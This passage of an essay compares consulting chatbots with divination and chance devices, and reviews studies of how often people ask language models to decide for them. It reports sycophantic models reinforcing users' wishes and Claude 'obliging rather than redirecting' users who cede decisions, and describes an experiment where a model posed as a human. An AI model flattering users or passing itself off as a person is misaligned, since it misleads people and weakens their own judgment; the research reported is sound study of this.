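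A draw also protects the families only once they are entered in it. An officer who dislikes one of them can score its claim a point lower, so that it never reaches the tie. Someone has to decide what counts as a tie and which families are in it, and the draw cannot correct that decision.

*Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao, 2025) recounts how a New York judge tossed a coin to decide whether to jail someone for 20 days or 30. Critics objected to the method rather than the length of the sentence, saying the coin toss "offended this society's commitment to rationality". Stone's argument could justify it only if the legal reasons for 20 days and 30 days were equally strong, and even then the judge could have chosen 25. A housing officer's use of a lottery is easier to defend because she cannot split an apartment.

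The draw benefits the officer partly by protecting her. In *Chance in Social Affairs* (1959), the Norwegian sociologist Vilhelm Aubert argued that chance devices can relieve people of having to answer for a choice. John Danaher makes a related case for handing machines the "tragic" choices in which every option wrongs someone. The officer can truthfully tell the losing family that nobody preferred their rivals. A Yoruba diviner offers something similar to a man who wants to build his house away from his brother, but the brother has to respect the diviner. The losing family doesn't have to believe anything about gods or birds, only that the draw was fair and the two claims were equal, though they may dispute that the claims were equal.

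### When neither option is better

The bookkeeper's options are harder to compare than the housing officer's. Staying in her job would give her a steady income and colleagues she likes, while leaving would give her time and perhaps better health. She may think about this for weeks without finding either option better, but that does not make them equal.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has a test for whether two options are exactly equal. Suppose the employer offers the bookkeeper another $200 a year. If staying and leaving had been equal, the extra money would make staying better and the choice easy. But she would probably find the choice as hard as before. Chang argues that the options were therefore never equal, and since neither was better, they must stand in some other relation, which she calls being "on a par".

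Some philosophers reply that one option is better and the bookkeeper does not know which. The $200 doesn't settle the choice because it is small compared with her uncertainty. On this view, she should try to find out more before tossing a coin, for example by asking what other employers pay. If Chang is right, she could know everything about both futures and still not know which to choose.

Chang thinks it is fine to toss a coin between equal options but strange to choose a career that way. When options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one of them and so give herself a new reason to choose it. She might decide to be someone who puts her health ahead of her salary. In a 2014 talk, Chang described people who never do this as drifters, who let the world write the story of their lives. By that standard, the bookkeeper who tosses a coin is avoiding the most important part of the decision,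 which is committing to an option.

Will Buckingham is more sympathetic to chance. In Wayward Things' *Divination and the Art of Choosing Well*, he describes Taiwanese temples crowded at the weekend with people throwing poe, wooden divination blocks, to ask whom to marry or whether to move overseas. His own example of a hard choice is whether to become a hermit or a pastry chef. He accepts most of Chang's account but thinks it leaves out two things. One is time, because becoming a pastry chef takes years of holding to the choice through setbacks. The other is where new reasons come from once a person has used up the old ones. Buckingham suggests that they can come from activities that are not especially rational, including play, friendship and divination.

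How well this works probably depends on what the person believes. A worshipper who thinks the earth god understands the property market gets the same kind of reason from a favorable throw of the blocks as she would from a well-informed friend. An unbeliever gets no such reason, but she may still benefit from having to turn a vague worry into a yes-or-no question and from living with one of the answers for a few minutes.

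Buckingham's point about time seems to me the better reply to the charge of evasion. Chang wants the bookkeeper to commit to one of the options, and she can do that after a coin toss as well as before it. If the coin comes up heads and she resigns, finds new work and makes a success of it, she has committed to the choice, though a little late. She hasn't committed to it if she resigns and spends the next year telling people she only did so because of the coin.

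### What a toss reveals about the person

People are often advised to toss a coin and notice, while it is in the air, which side they are hoping for. The classicist Peter Struck gives a similar account of ancient Greek divination. In Hong's summary, people know some things without knowing how they know them, and divination let the Greeks bring this "surplus knowledge" to the surface. On this view, the bookkeeper already has an answer and the coin helps her notice it.

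Psychologists have found some support for this familiar advice. In *Catalyzing Decisions* (2019), Mariela Jaffé, Leonie Reutner and Rainer Greifeneder report that tossing a coin strengthened people's feelings about their options. *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?* (2019), by Douneva, Jaffé and Greifeneder, reports that people wanted less additional information after tossing a coin. But a stronger feeling is not necessarily more accurate, and people may stop looking for information because they are tired of the question.

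Disappointment is especially easy to misread, because people often dislike losing an option, whichever one it is. If the coin comes up "leave" and the bookkeeper is disappointed, she may conclude that she wants to stay, even though she might have been just as disappointed by "stay". Before acting on her reaction, she could imagine the opposite result and compare the two reactions, since only a difference between them is evidence of what she prefers.

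Levitt's website gives a rough idea of how often a coin does more than reveal a preference. Heads made an important change about 12 percentage points more likely than tails did. If nobody deliberately defied the coin, it determined the choice of about one person in eight. The other seven may have learned something about themselves from the toss or may have ignored it, and these figures don't show which.

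Levitt also asked people how happy they were six months after the toss. Those whose toss favored an important change were happier on average than those whose toss went against it. Because the coin assigned people to the two groups at random, the groups should have been alike at the start. The difference between them can also be used to estimate the effect on people whose decisions the toss changed. As an invented example, suppose the "change" group was 0.2 points happier on a ten-point scale. If the toss changed the decisions of 12 percent of people and made no difference to anyone else's happiness, those 12 percent must have gained about 1.7 points on average (0.2 / 0.12). The estimate would be too high if some people felt bad merely because they had gone against the toss, or if people who regretted a change were less likely to answer the survey.

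Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. If undecided people had a good sense of what would make them happy, those who changed and those who stayed should have done about equally well. The coin seems to have helped some of them overcome an unhelpful reluctance to change, which is a different benefit from self-knowledge. A friend with firm opinions might have helped in the same way.

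### Regret and the decision to toss

A coin may also make a bad result easier to live with. Shao argues that people regret a choice more when they feel they controlled it, and that after a toss they tend to attribute the result to luck. In his example, a diner is choosing between two restaurants and remembers that one is much better, but not which. A meal at the better one is worth 10 to him and a meal at the other 5, so each choice is worth 7.5 on average. Tossing a coin has the same average value, but he will regret ending up in the wrong restaurant less, so Shao concludes that he should toss the coin.

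Shao thinks a coin can be the best choice even when the diner leans slightly toward restaurant A. If he is 51 percent confident in A, choosing it is worth 7.55 before regret, compared with 7.5 for the coin, so the coin is better if it reduces his expected regret by more than 0.05. This advantage disappears quickly as he becomes more confident. Suppose he would feel regret worth 2 points after deliberately choosing the wrong restaurant. At 51 percent confidence, the coin has to reduce that regret by only about 7 percent to be worth using. At 60 percent it has to reduce it by 70 percent, and above about 64 percent even a coin that eliminated regret would not be worth using. Shao's argument therefore supports using a coin for near-ties, but not when a person is fairly sure what to do.

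Shao claims only that the coin reduces the *sense* of responsibility. His own example suggests that it does not reduce the responsibility itself. In the film *The Dark Knight*, the district attorney Harvey Dent becomes a villain who tosses a coin to decide whether to kill people, and viewers still blame him for the killings.

Dent doesn't control how the coin lands, but he controls nearly everything else. He chooses to toss it, decides what heads and tails will mean, and pulls the trigger afterward. The philosopher Eugene Chislenko, whom Shao discusses, points out that the preliminary choices cannot all be random, because each new toss would require another decision about which coin to use and what each side stands for.

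A lottery can excuse someone from having reasons for the result, but not for holding the lottery. A doctor might toss a coin to choose between two drugs. If good trials have found them equally safe and effective, he has no reason to prefer either for this patient, and he doesn't need one. If the trials found that the second drug cures twice as many people, he can't defend giving the first by saying that the coin came up heads, because he would still have to justify tossing it. Someone who consults a chatbot has likewise chosen to ask it and chosen what to ask, whether or not its answer counts as a lottery.

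## Where language models resemble oracles and where they do not

Writers on AI often compare chatbots to oracles, usually as a warning. The comparison helps with the bookkeeper's excuse only if it supports an argument about responsibility, which might go as follows:

1. Oracles displace responsibility because their answers seem to come from no interested person, by a process the client cannot inspect, and because other people credit them.
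2. Language models share these features.
3. So consulting a language model displaces responsibility in the same way.

The first premise combines Boyer's account with Park's, so it rests partly on evidence that lacked a comparison group. Even if the first premise is true, the second needs checking one feature at a time, because a chatbot might have the features that make a person feel less responsible but lack the ones that make her friends agree that she is.

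### Whose answer it is

Some anthropologists have applied Boyer's idea of ostensive detachment to chatbots. *On Algorithmic Divination*, an essay on CASTAC's anthropology blog, calls ChatGPT perhaps "the pinnacle of oracular detachment". The quantity of a language model's training data has the same effect as the diviner's pebbles, because the model learns from more text than anyone could read and no particular person seems to have written its reply.

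Onlookers can watch a diviner's pebbles fall, but nobody outside the company can watch it train a language model. Users have to trust that nobody arranged the answer, although developers do arrange it to some extent when they choose the training text and decide which replies to reward. In *Deus ex machina*, the anthropologist Keane and the law professor Shapiro (2023) argue that AI and divination both seem independent of the people behind them but are not. Their main concern is "godbots", chatbots that speak as Krishna or Jesus. A dishonest developer could make one recommend whatever suited him. They report that some Krishna apps had already advised killing unbelievers and supporting India's ruling party.

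Diviners had interests, as do the companies behind language models, so the comparison can still hold. It depends on whether the source has a stake in the particular question. The company behind the bookkeeper's chatbot gains nothing if she leaves her job, so on that question it is about as disinterested as a diviner from a distant village. It does have a stake in whether she cancels her subscription, so its chatbot would be a poor source of advice about that.

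Sycophancy is a bigger problem, because it lets the bookkeeper's own wishes influence the answer. Cheng and colleagues point out that a traditional oracle's response does not depend on what the person hopes for, while a language model's may reinforce those hopes. Their claim about traditional oracles holds for coins and poisoned fowls, but not for some human diviners, such as those among the Ndembu, who worked toward the answer most of their clients already favored.

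Suppose half of the people who ask a chatbot whether to quit are leaning toward leaving and half toward staying, and the chatbot recommends what the person is leaning toward 80 percent of the time. Of every ten people told to leave, eight were already leaning that way. If they had flipped a coin instead, it would be five. A friend who knew this would take "the chatbot told me to" mainly as a sign that the bookkeeper wanted to leave, and would have little reason to blame the chatbot instead of her.

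Sycophancy can also undo the benefit that Leeson found in oracles, which depends on both quarreling neighbors following the same verdict. Suppose each man instead privately asks his own chatbot who is in the right, and each chatbot backs its user 80 percent of the time. If both men act on the answers, both will press for an apology 64 percent of the time, compared with one time in nine without an oracle. Either man would do better to give way if he realized that his neighbor was getting the same encouragement. Earlier research cited by Cheng and colleagues provides some evidence of this effect in real quarrels. It found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to apologize or repair the relationship.

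### What the client can check

*Algorithmic Divination* (Lazaro, 2023) describes three ways a predictive algorithm can be opaque. Laypeople may be unable to follow a program that specialists understand, much as most Romans could not read a sheep's liver. Specialists may be unable to say why a system that learned from data produced a particular result. And a company may keep the details secret. Lazaro writes about systems such as credit scoring, but all three descriptions fit the bookkeeper's chatbot.

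Keane and Shapiro think much of a language model's appeal comes from its opacity. A full explanation of how a model reached its answer would be about as long and complicated as the model itself, and so of little use. People have often treated sources that are inexplicable, bodiless and apparently all-knowing as divine. In the University of Michigan interview *Are you there, AI?*, Keane adds that nobody has to believe in a god for this to work: "You just need to feel that AI surpasses humans."

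An opaque process can still produce an answer that people can check. A man whose fowl has died can repeat the test on another one, but he cannot get reasons for the first result. The bookkeeper can ask the chatbot for its reasons and test some of them. If it says her savings will last eight months, she can do the sum herself, and if it says she may leave at once, she can read her contract. In 2023 Keane and Shapiro complained that chatbots gave a single answer without sources or alternatives. That complaint is now partly out of date, because many chatbots search the web and link to what they find. The stated reasons may still leave out what decided the answer. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), among others, on this problem.

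Language models resemble oracles less when their answers are easy to check. The CASTAC essay describes a team at a programming event in 2023 as consulting an oracle. One of its authors watched the team use ChatGPT while translating software from one programming language into another, and saw them treat it rather like a senior colleague. But the programmers could run the code to see whether it worked. The comparison fits the bookkeeper better, because she cannot try out her resignation first.

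Unlike a coin or a fowl, a language model also has a good deal of real information. Lazaro finds an early version of the dispute over whether to trust a method that no one can explain in Cicero's *On Divination*, from 44 BC. Cicero's brother Quintus defends divination by its results, saying that people need not know why a sign works as long as it does. Cicero asks what a cleft in a liver could have to do with finding treasure. Big data enthusiasts argue much as Quintus did, but they can have a better case, because a bank can count how often its credit scores correctly predict who will default. Lazaro cites findings that AI systems for judging loan applicants discriminate about 40 percent less than human loan officers.

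A bank with figures like these can say that it relied on something with a good record, as a patient relies on a doctor. The Yoruba man who moved across town can say instead that he did not choose the site. Lazaro groups these defenses together when he writes, quoting another author, that data now serve as omens once did "to immunize decision-making against failure". But evidence that the source is unreliable defeats the bank's defense, whereas the Yoruba man's survives as long as his relatives respect the diviner.

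The bookkeeper's excuse falls between the two. She might say that the chatbot has more information about careers than she does, and she may be right. But that doesn't show that it has a good record of advising people on whether to leave their jobs. To use the bank's defense, she would need some idea of how people like her fared after following such advice, compared with people who ignored it.

### Vague oracles and specific chatbots

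According to the Greek historian Herodotus, King Croesus of Lydia asked the oracle at Delphi whether he should attack Persia. The oracle answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost, and the empire he destroyed was his own. When he complained, the priestess replied that he should have asked which empire the oracle meant, and that he had only himself to blame.

The ambiguity protected the oracle and left Croesus responsible for how he read the answer. It also gave him a chance to think, which he did not take. Cheng and colleagues argue that much of the benefit of consulting an oracle came from wording the question and noticing one's own reaction to an unclear reply. Language models tend to remove that work because, when a question leaves out something important, they often make an assumption and commit to an answer rather than ask. A chatbot might have given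 Croesus a plan for the invasion instead of an ambiguous reply.

Some traditional oracles also gave clear answers. The Zande poison test gave yes-or-no verdicts, as does a coin. But a language model relieves someone of a decision more effectively than an oracle whose answers need interpreting. If the bookkeeper had received a riddle, she would have had to decide what it meant, and she would probably remember doing so. A reply that recommends leaving her job and includes a draft resignation letter gives her much less to remember deciding.

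### Asking until the answer is right

A person who dislikes a chatbot's answer can open a new conversation and ask again. Suppose the model answers "leave" to the bookkeeper's question 60 percent of the time and "stay" 40 percent of the time, and she secretly wants permission to stay. The chance of three "leave" answers in a row is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. If she asks up to three times and stops at the first "stay", she has about a 78 percent chance of getting the answer she wants, even though the model answers "leave" more often.

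| What she does | Chance that she ends up with "stay" |
|---|---|
| Asks once | 40% |
| Asks up to three times, stopping at the first "stay" | 78% |
| Asks up to five times, stopping at the first "stay" | 92% |
| Asks exactly three times and follows the majority | 35% |
| Asks exactly three times and stays only if all three agree | 6% |

Repeating a question to a language model slightly favors the answer the model gives more often, provided the person asking commits beforehand to asking three times and accepting the majority answer. But if she decides after each reply whether to ask again, repetition favors the answer she wants, because she can stop when she gets it.

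Many traditional procedures fix at least part of the rule beforehand, as with the Taiwanese worshippers' three favorable throws or the Azande's second bird. Lazaro quotes Hong and Henrich's comparison with scientific experiments, in which repetition guards against chance results. A determined client can get around any of these rules by starting again after a failure. If the bookkeeper required three "stay" answers in a row but allowed herself unlimited attempts, she would get them after about 24 questions on average.

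Repeating a question is easier with a chatbot. Asking one 24 times might take half an hour and cost nothing, while a man consulting a poison oracle would have to poison another fowl each time. Sapiens' *The Age of Digital Divination* notes that in many societies diviners charge a lot and not everyone has access to one. This excludes people who cannot pay, but it also makes shopping for an answer harder. Neighbors could also learn of a visit to a diviner and might remember that the man had already asked, whereas the bookkeeper can delete earlier conversations without anyone knowing.

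The figures in the table assume that each question starts a new conversation. If she keeps asking in the same conversation, the model also works from its earlier answers and her complaint about them, which may push a sycophantic model toward "stay" faster than chance would.

The 60 percent figure is invented, but models do switch sides on questions of this kind. Vardi and Sedoc gave seven models 100 choices between two options, none with a right answer that could easily be checked. They repeated each question ten times and also varied its form, for example by reversing the order of the options. The steadiest model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, switched at least once on 25 of the 100 questions. The least steady, a small Llama model, switched on 81.

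These totals overstate how erratic the models are, because a single switch was enough to count. A model that gave its less common answer 5 percent of the time would still have about a 40 percent chance of switching at least once in ten repeats. But the models' stated confidence did not reliably indicate whether they would switch. One question was whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat venue. Two models said they were 100 percent confident in their answer, and both switched when they got the identical question again.

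Vardi and Sedoc point out that switching may be reasonable when two options are close. This suggests a better use for repetition. If the bookkeeper asked ten times and got six "leave" answers and four "stay" answers, she would learn that the model had no strong basis for either, which she could not have learned from a single confident reply. She would then have a poor excuse for following any one of the ten answers.

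### Whether other people credit the answer

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he used AI tools such as ChatGPT in his work. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes him as saying he used them "quite often", "if for nothing else than for a second opinion". He would ask what others had done, and whether his government should think the complete opposite.

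The Swedish prime minister was hardly using chatbots as oracles, since he asked them for material to think with and did not suggest that they had settled anything. He still drew criticism. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, told the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Jacobs, in *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots for insight*, reports an objection to trusting political reasoning to a system run by an outside company.

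Dignum's remark is close to the opposite of what Park's argument would predict for a respected oracle. A Yoruba diviner makes a decision easier to accept because he is outside the quarrel. To Kristersson's critics, the chatbot's position outside the government was the problem, and consulting it gave him one more thing to answer for. The case is only a weak test, though. No unpopular policy was at stake, Kristersson was not trying to shift the blame for one, and critics who talk to newspapers may not be typical of voters. (In October 2026 the Swedish government blocked ChatGPT and Claude, but according to Collins (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude blocked by Swedish government over "problematic" security concerns*, the worry was that sensitive information could end up in them.)

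Boyer argues that political leaders who say they are "following the science" are doing what diviners' clients do. They present a choice as something they found out, so that they can avoid conflict and shift responsibility away from themselves. The phrase helps them because many voters respect science. A prime minister who said he was following ChatGPT would probably not get the same benefit, at least for now.

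*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarizes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which people saw public decisions by AI as less legitimate than those by humans. Legitimacy was higher when AI supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and people consistently rejected fully autonomous decisions. This makes it harder to use AI as an oracle, because an official who hands over more of a decision can more easily say it was not his, but people find the decision less acceptable. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed since.

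*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which 1,201 people in Britain read scenarios about AI in public administration. When the scenarios described gains in efficiency, people trusted the government more but felt less in control. When the scenarios emphasized the risks of handing decisions over to AI, both trust and the sense of control fell. The survey measured loss of control partly by whether people agreed that "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". It treats agreement as a sign of trouble, whereas on Park's account a successful diviner calms his clients' relatives by giving them much the same impression.

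The difference may depend on who is supposed to decide. The Yoruba man was not elected to choose a house site for his relatives, and they may be glad to have no one to blame. Citizens expect officials to answer for what they do, so they see a decision with no visible author as an evasion. Reassuring them about the technology may not help much. In a 2023 Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues, also in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, general information about ethical AI did little to increase trust or support, which depended more on what people already thought of AI and the government.

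AI can make an unwelcome decision easier to accept, but the best example does so very differently from an oracle. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences with a policy issue, and an interactive display shows those experiences alongside the predicted support for the policy. In a randomized experiment with 181 people, all of whom faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, using the display increased trust and made the decisions seem more legitimate. The display showed people the experiences of those on the other side, whereas an oracle settles a quarrel by hiding who wanted what. The experiment did not compare the display with an anonymous verdict, so an oracle might have worked too.

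### Felt and attributed responsibility

To feel less responsible, the bookkeeper needs only to believe that the answer came from something that knows more than she does, even if nobody else agrees. A hidden process, an air of knowing everything and a plain verdict all help with this, and they are the features in which language models most resemble oracles, though only some oracles gave plain verdicts. Privacy may help too, because nobody is there to point out that she wrote the question. Sycophancy and repeated asking make the answer more hers, which should weaken the effect, but only if she notices them. The argument's conclusion therefore seems likely to be true of felt responsibility sometimes. There is little direct evidence. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who defer to AI may feel less ownership of their judgments and actions, but add that these effects remain unclear.

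How responsible the bookkeeper feels also depends on what she does with the answer. In a comment on the CASTAC essay, Zeitlyn remarks that advice can help people work out what they want even when they do not follow it. If she reads "leave", thinks about it for a week and resigns because she realizes she has been miserable since spring, she may feel more responsible than if she had never asked.

The argument is harder to make for attributed responsibility, because it needs an audience that credits the source. Many people do not yet credit chatbots this way, particularly when an official consults one. They often cannot see the consultation, and they may reply that the person could have checked the answer or asked differently. The argument could still hold among people who all consult chatbots and respect the results. The bookkeeper's friend may be one of them, and she can easily test the excuse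 by asking the same chatbot. But she will have to describe the bookkeeper's year in her own words, and if she remembers it as a good job with one bad manager, the chatbot may well say that the bookkeeper should stay.

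## How often people ask language models to judge or decide for them

Questions like the bookkeeper's are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, each from a different user, in March and April 2026. In roughly 6 percent, the user asked what to do in their own life, and about a quarter of those questions concerned work. Only 22 percent of the people asking mentioned having looked for help elsewhere.

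These figures combine people who used the chatbot as an oracle with people who only wanted help thinking a question through.

### Four oracle roles and their counterparts

Cheng and colleagues separate the two groups by how people word their requests. They divide personal questions into four tasks: understanding oneself or other people, judging right and wrong, choosing what to do, and writing to someone. The first two concern the user's beliefs, and the last two concern the user's actions. For each task, the user can ask the model for an answer or for material to work one out. The example prompts are theirs.

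| Task | Oracle role | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why do I keep procrastinating?" | Contextualizer: "List common reasons for procrastination" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
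| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Can you make my email more concise" |

The scheme excludes factual questions, coding and fiction. It also excludes confiding in a chatbot ("I am feeling sad"), because the researchers did not want to guess at requests that users had not made.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, sorted the messages, and two people labeled a sample of 219 as a check. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement was 0.71 with one person and 0.65 with the other, while the two people's agreement with each other was about 0.67. So the model was about as reliable as a second person, on a task where people often disagree.

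A more serious problem is that wording doesn't reliably show what someone wants. People often ask friends "What should I do?" without promising to follow the advice. The bookkeeper could type "Should I quit?" intending to obey the answer, or because it is the shortest way to start a discussion, and the classifier would label both as a request for a decision. It would also miss someone who asks for options and then takes the first one without thinking. The counts therefore measure how often people ask for a verdict, but prompts can't show whether the answer settled the question, as an oracle's must.

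### Counting the requests

Cheng and colleagues first applied the scheme to nearly 69,000 prompts from two public collections. WildChat supplied 60,376 prompts from conversations with ChatGPT between February 2023 and May 2024. The other 8,526 came from ThoughtTrace, which recorded 1,058 people using a range of models in 2026. Most prompts in both collections did not ask a personal question.

Among those that did, more than 90 percent of the questions about beliefs were oracle use. This may be partly because of how people normally phrase questions in English. Someone puzzled by a friend's message will naturally ask what it means, and hardly anyone would ask for "a few ways this text could be interpreted". "What are my options?", however, is a normal question about choosing an action. For choices like the bookkeeper's, people asked for a decision 44 percent of the time in WildChat and 45 percent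 in ThoughtTrace, and slightly more often asked for help with deciding. For writing, the oracle share was a little over half.

In ThoughtTrace, men made oracle requests more often than women, and people under 34 more often than older people.

People may not share their most personal conversations with a public collection, so the researchers also built a tool that let people upload their chat histories. The tool labeled each message, and donors shared the labels without the text. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had enough past conversations, and 52 of those finished. They donated labels for 140,834 messages, dated from December 2022 to August 2026.

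The oracle share of the donors' personal questions rose over those years, and its correlation with time was 0.80 (1 would be a perfectly straight rise). Requests for decisions and interpretations grew as a share of the total, while requests for possible approaches shrank.

The start of this trend rests on very little data. The first three-month period contains 82 messages from three people, while the last contains 23,714 from all 52. If the people who took up chatbots later asked for verdicts more often from the beginning, the share would have risen without anyone changing their habits. The trend is also weaker when oracle use is measured as a share of all messages, including those about code or recipes. That share rose from 7.3 percent (six messages) in the first period to 13.0 percent in the last, a trend that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.11).

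Because the early data are sparse, a narrower comparison covers only September 2024 to August 2026. In that period, the odds that a donor's message about work or study asked for a decision grew by about 35 percent a year. Messages about relationships showed no such growth. The odds that a message asked for a judgment, such as whether a manager had been unfair, grew by about 49 percent a year for work and study and 31 percent for relationships. But people asked the model to write things for them less often over time, so they were not handing over more tasks of every kind.

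### What people think they ask for

Before seeing any results, the donors ranked the ways they had used AI. "Decide what I should do" came fourth in their rankings but first in their messages. Getting more information to make a judgment came second in the rankings but second to last in the messages. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent use.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that people don't realize how much they use models as oracles. Another possibility is that the donors reported why they asked, while the classifier labeled what they typed. If the bookkeeper types "Should I quit?" to start a discussion, she might honestly report that AI helped her "think through possible options", but the classifier would count her question as a request for a decision.

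All but one of the donors accepted the report on their use as accurate, and two thirds expressed surprise. One donor "felt a little gross" after learning how often they had asked what to do. The donors' agreement is more convincing than people's common acceptance of horoscopes, because the donors saw examples of their own prompts next to the classifier's labels.

Donors who were surprised did not always regret their use of AI. Twenty-five donors said they used it about as much as they wanted, 23 said more and four said less. The most common resolution, made by 19 donors, was to rely on it less for answers, but nobody has yet checked whether they did.

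### Whether people ask a machine for more than they ask a person

People asked one another to make decisions for them long before chatbots existed, so a high rate of oracle use might not be new. To test this, Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 520 people. Each participant chose a dilemma they were facing, such as whether to take a job offer, and discussed it with one of three AI models over six to eight turns. Half knew they were talking to an AI, while the other half believed they were talking to another participant. For the second group, the model posed as a human, with delays added to make this convincing.

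Oracle requests made up 20.0 percent of the messages to the AI and 11.1 percent of the messages to the supposed human. The difference remained after the researchers excluded 68 people who found the supposed human unconvincing.

Most of the gap between the AI and the supposed human opened up during the conversation. Oracle requests made up 29.7 percent of first messages to the AI and 26.4 percent of those to the supposed human, a difference small enough to be chance. If everyone sent seven messages, the later ones must have averaged about 18 percent for the AI and 9 percent for the human. People may expect more authoritative answers from a machine, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the effect should have appeared in the first message, before the partner had replied. Something in the replies probably caused most of it. Getting a verdict from the AI may prompt people to ask for another,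 while replies from a model pretending to be a stranger on the internet may not have that effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the partner's style from people's beliefs about the partner.

Beliefs about AI seem to play some part in whether people make oracle requests. Participants who described AI with a warmer metaphor before the conversation were more likely to make at least one such request, though this is only a correlation.

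The participants also said which way they were leaning before and after the conversation. Those who talked to the AI asked for more decisions than those who talked to the supposed human, but their leanings shifted no further (1.03 points against 1.06). People who made at least one oracle request shifted further than people who made none, but they may have been less settled to begin with.

An earlier three-week study by some of the same researchers provides more direct evidence on replies. In that study, 1,015 people talked regularly with one of three chatbots. One was sycophantic, one challenged whatever the user said, and one was balanced. Cheng and colleagues ran their classifier on the 95,405 messages. Oracle requests made up 5.4 percent of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5 percent to the challenging one and 4.4 percent to the balanced one.

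Users of the challenging chatbot increasingly asked it to judge whether things were right or wrong, perhaps because it constantly made such judgments itself. This is surprising, since an argumentative partner might be expected to make people think for themselves. Users of the sycophantic chatbot increasingly asked it for explanations of themselves and other people. Both chatbots took a side. Because the original study assigned people to chatbots at random, the differences are good evidence that a model's behavior affects what people ask it for. The effect is small, about one extra oracle request in every hundred messages.

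### Making the answers less oracular

If models' replies encourage users to make oracle requests, developers could change those replies. Cheng and colleagues call a reply oracular when it gives the user an interpretation, a decision or a script. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, "Yes, you should" is oracular even if it comes with good evidence. A reply that gives facts about PhD programs, or asks what the person hopes to get from one, is not oracular.

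Their simplest method was to add a note to the prompt saying that the user wanted to figure the matter out for themselves. This consistently made replies less oracular, while a note saying that the user wanted a fast answer made them more oracular. When the researchers had each model infer the user's goal, the three commercial models inferred "fast answer" between 49 and 58 percent of the time, while the small open models did so at most 8 percent of the time. A commercial chatbot may give the bookkeeper a verdict partly because it infers that she wants a fast answer. Telling models to consider the user's long-term goals had no significant effect.

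The second method was further training. The researchers took thousands of prompts that had received oracular replies, generated a less oracular reply to each, and trained four small open models to prefer the new replies. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to make the preferred reply in each pair more probable relative to the other. The training worked about as well as the note.

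Both methods had a drawback, because the models that became least oracular also scored lowest on an automatic measure of quality. Nearly 200 people compared replies from before and after the training. They chose the less oracular reply 46 percent of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53 percent of the time when asked which they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation for themselves.

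Both numbers are close to an even split, so the less oracular replies were almost as popular, at least among these small models. But training on people's immediate choices would still push a company's models toward verdicts, since even a slight preference adds up over millions of comparisons. The donors were less keen on verdicts when asked in general terms what they wanted from an AI system. Of the 52 donors, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and help, 22 leaned toward help in reaching their own conclusion, and six leaned toward being told what to do.

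### Handing over much more

In the typology, planning an evening and planning a divorce count as the same kind of request. Sharma and colleagues looked for the conversations in which people leave the most to the model. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked, gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit a job who starts to put titles and pay above the creative fulfillment she actually cares about.

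The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person really values, so they had a model rate each conversation's *potential* to disempower the user. Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild. The severe label for actions applies to people who hand over many decisions in different parts of their lives. Some of these users asked the chatbot whether to shower or eat first, or told it to "think instead of me".

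Severe cases made up about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions, while mild cases of each kind made up between one in 50 and one in 70. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. These rates are lower than the donors' 13 percent, but the two studies counted different things. Cheng and colleagues counted single requests from people chosen because they discuss personal matters with chatbots, while Sharma and colleagues counted whole conversations, about 40 percent of which involved software.

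In the cases that Sharma and colleagues flagged, people usually asked the model for its judgment, with questions like "what should I do" or "am I wrong", and seldom argued with the reply. Anthropic describes this as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency, "and Claude obliging rather than redirecting". The transcripts support the claim that people asked, but "voluntarily" is more doubtful. Flagged conversations were much more common among users in a crisis, and someone who writes "I can't think for myself" has not made a free choice in the usual sense. Anthropic also has an interest in calling the choice voluntary, because it sells the chatbot and a voluntary user shares the responsibility for what follows.

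Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, but ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its value judgments. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a high rating. The ratings are therefore limited evidence that people might enjoy handing over a decision and resent it later.

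The share of rated conversations that were flagged also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

Through an Anthropic program for outside researchers, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab analyzed about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In more than half, people gave the model work that affected others or was hard to undo. They were most likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. But in nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction themselves, and they usually adapted what the model produced.

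### Why people ask

Counting how often people ask a model to judge or decide for them does not reveal why they ask. A bookkeeper would type the same words whether she wanted something to blame, was short of time or did not trust her own judgment.

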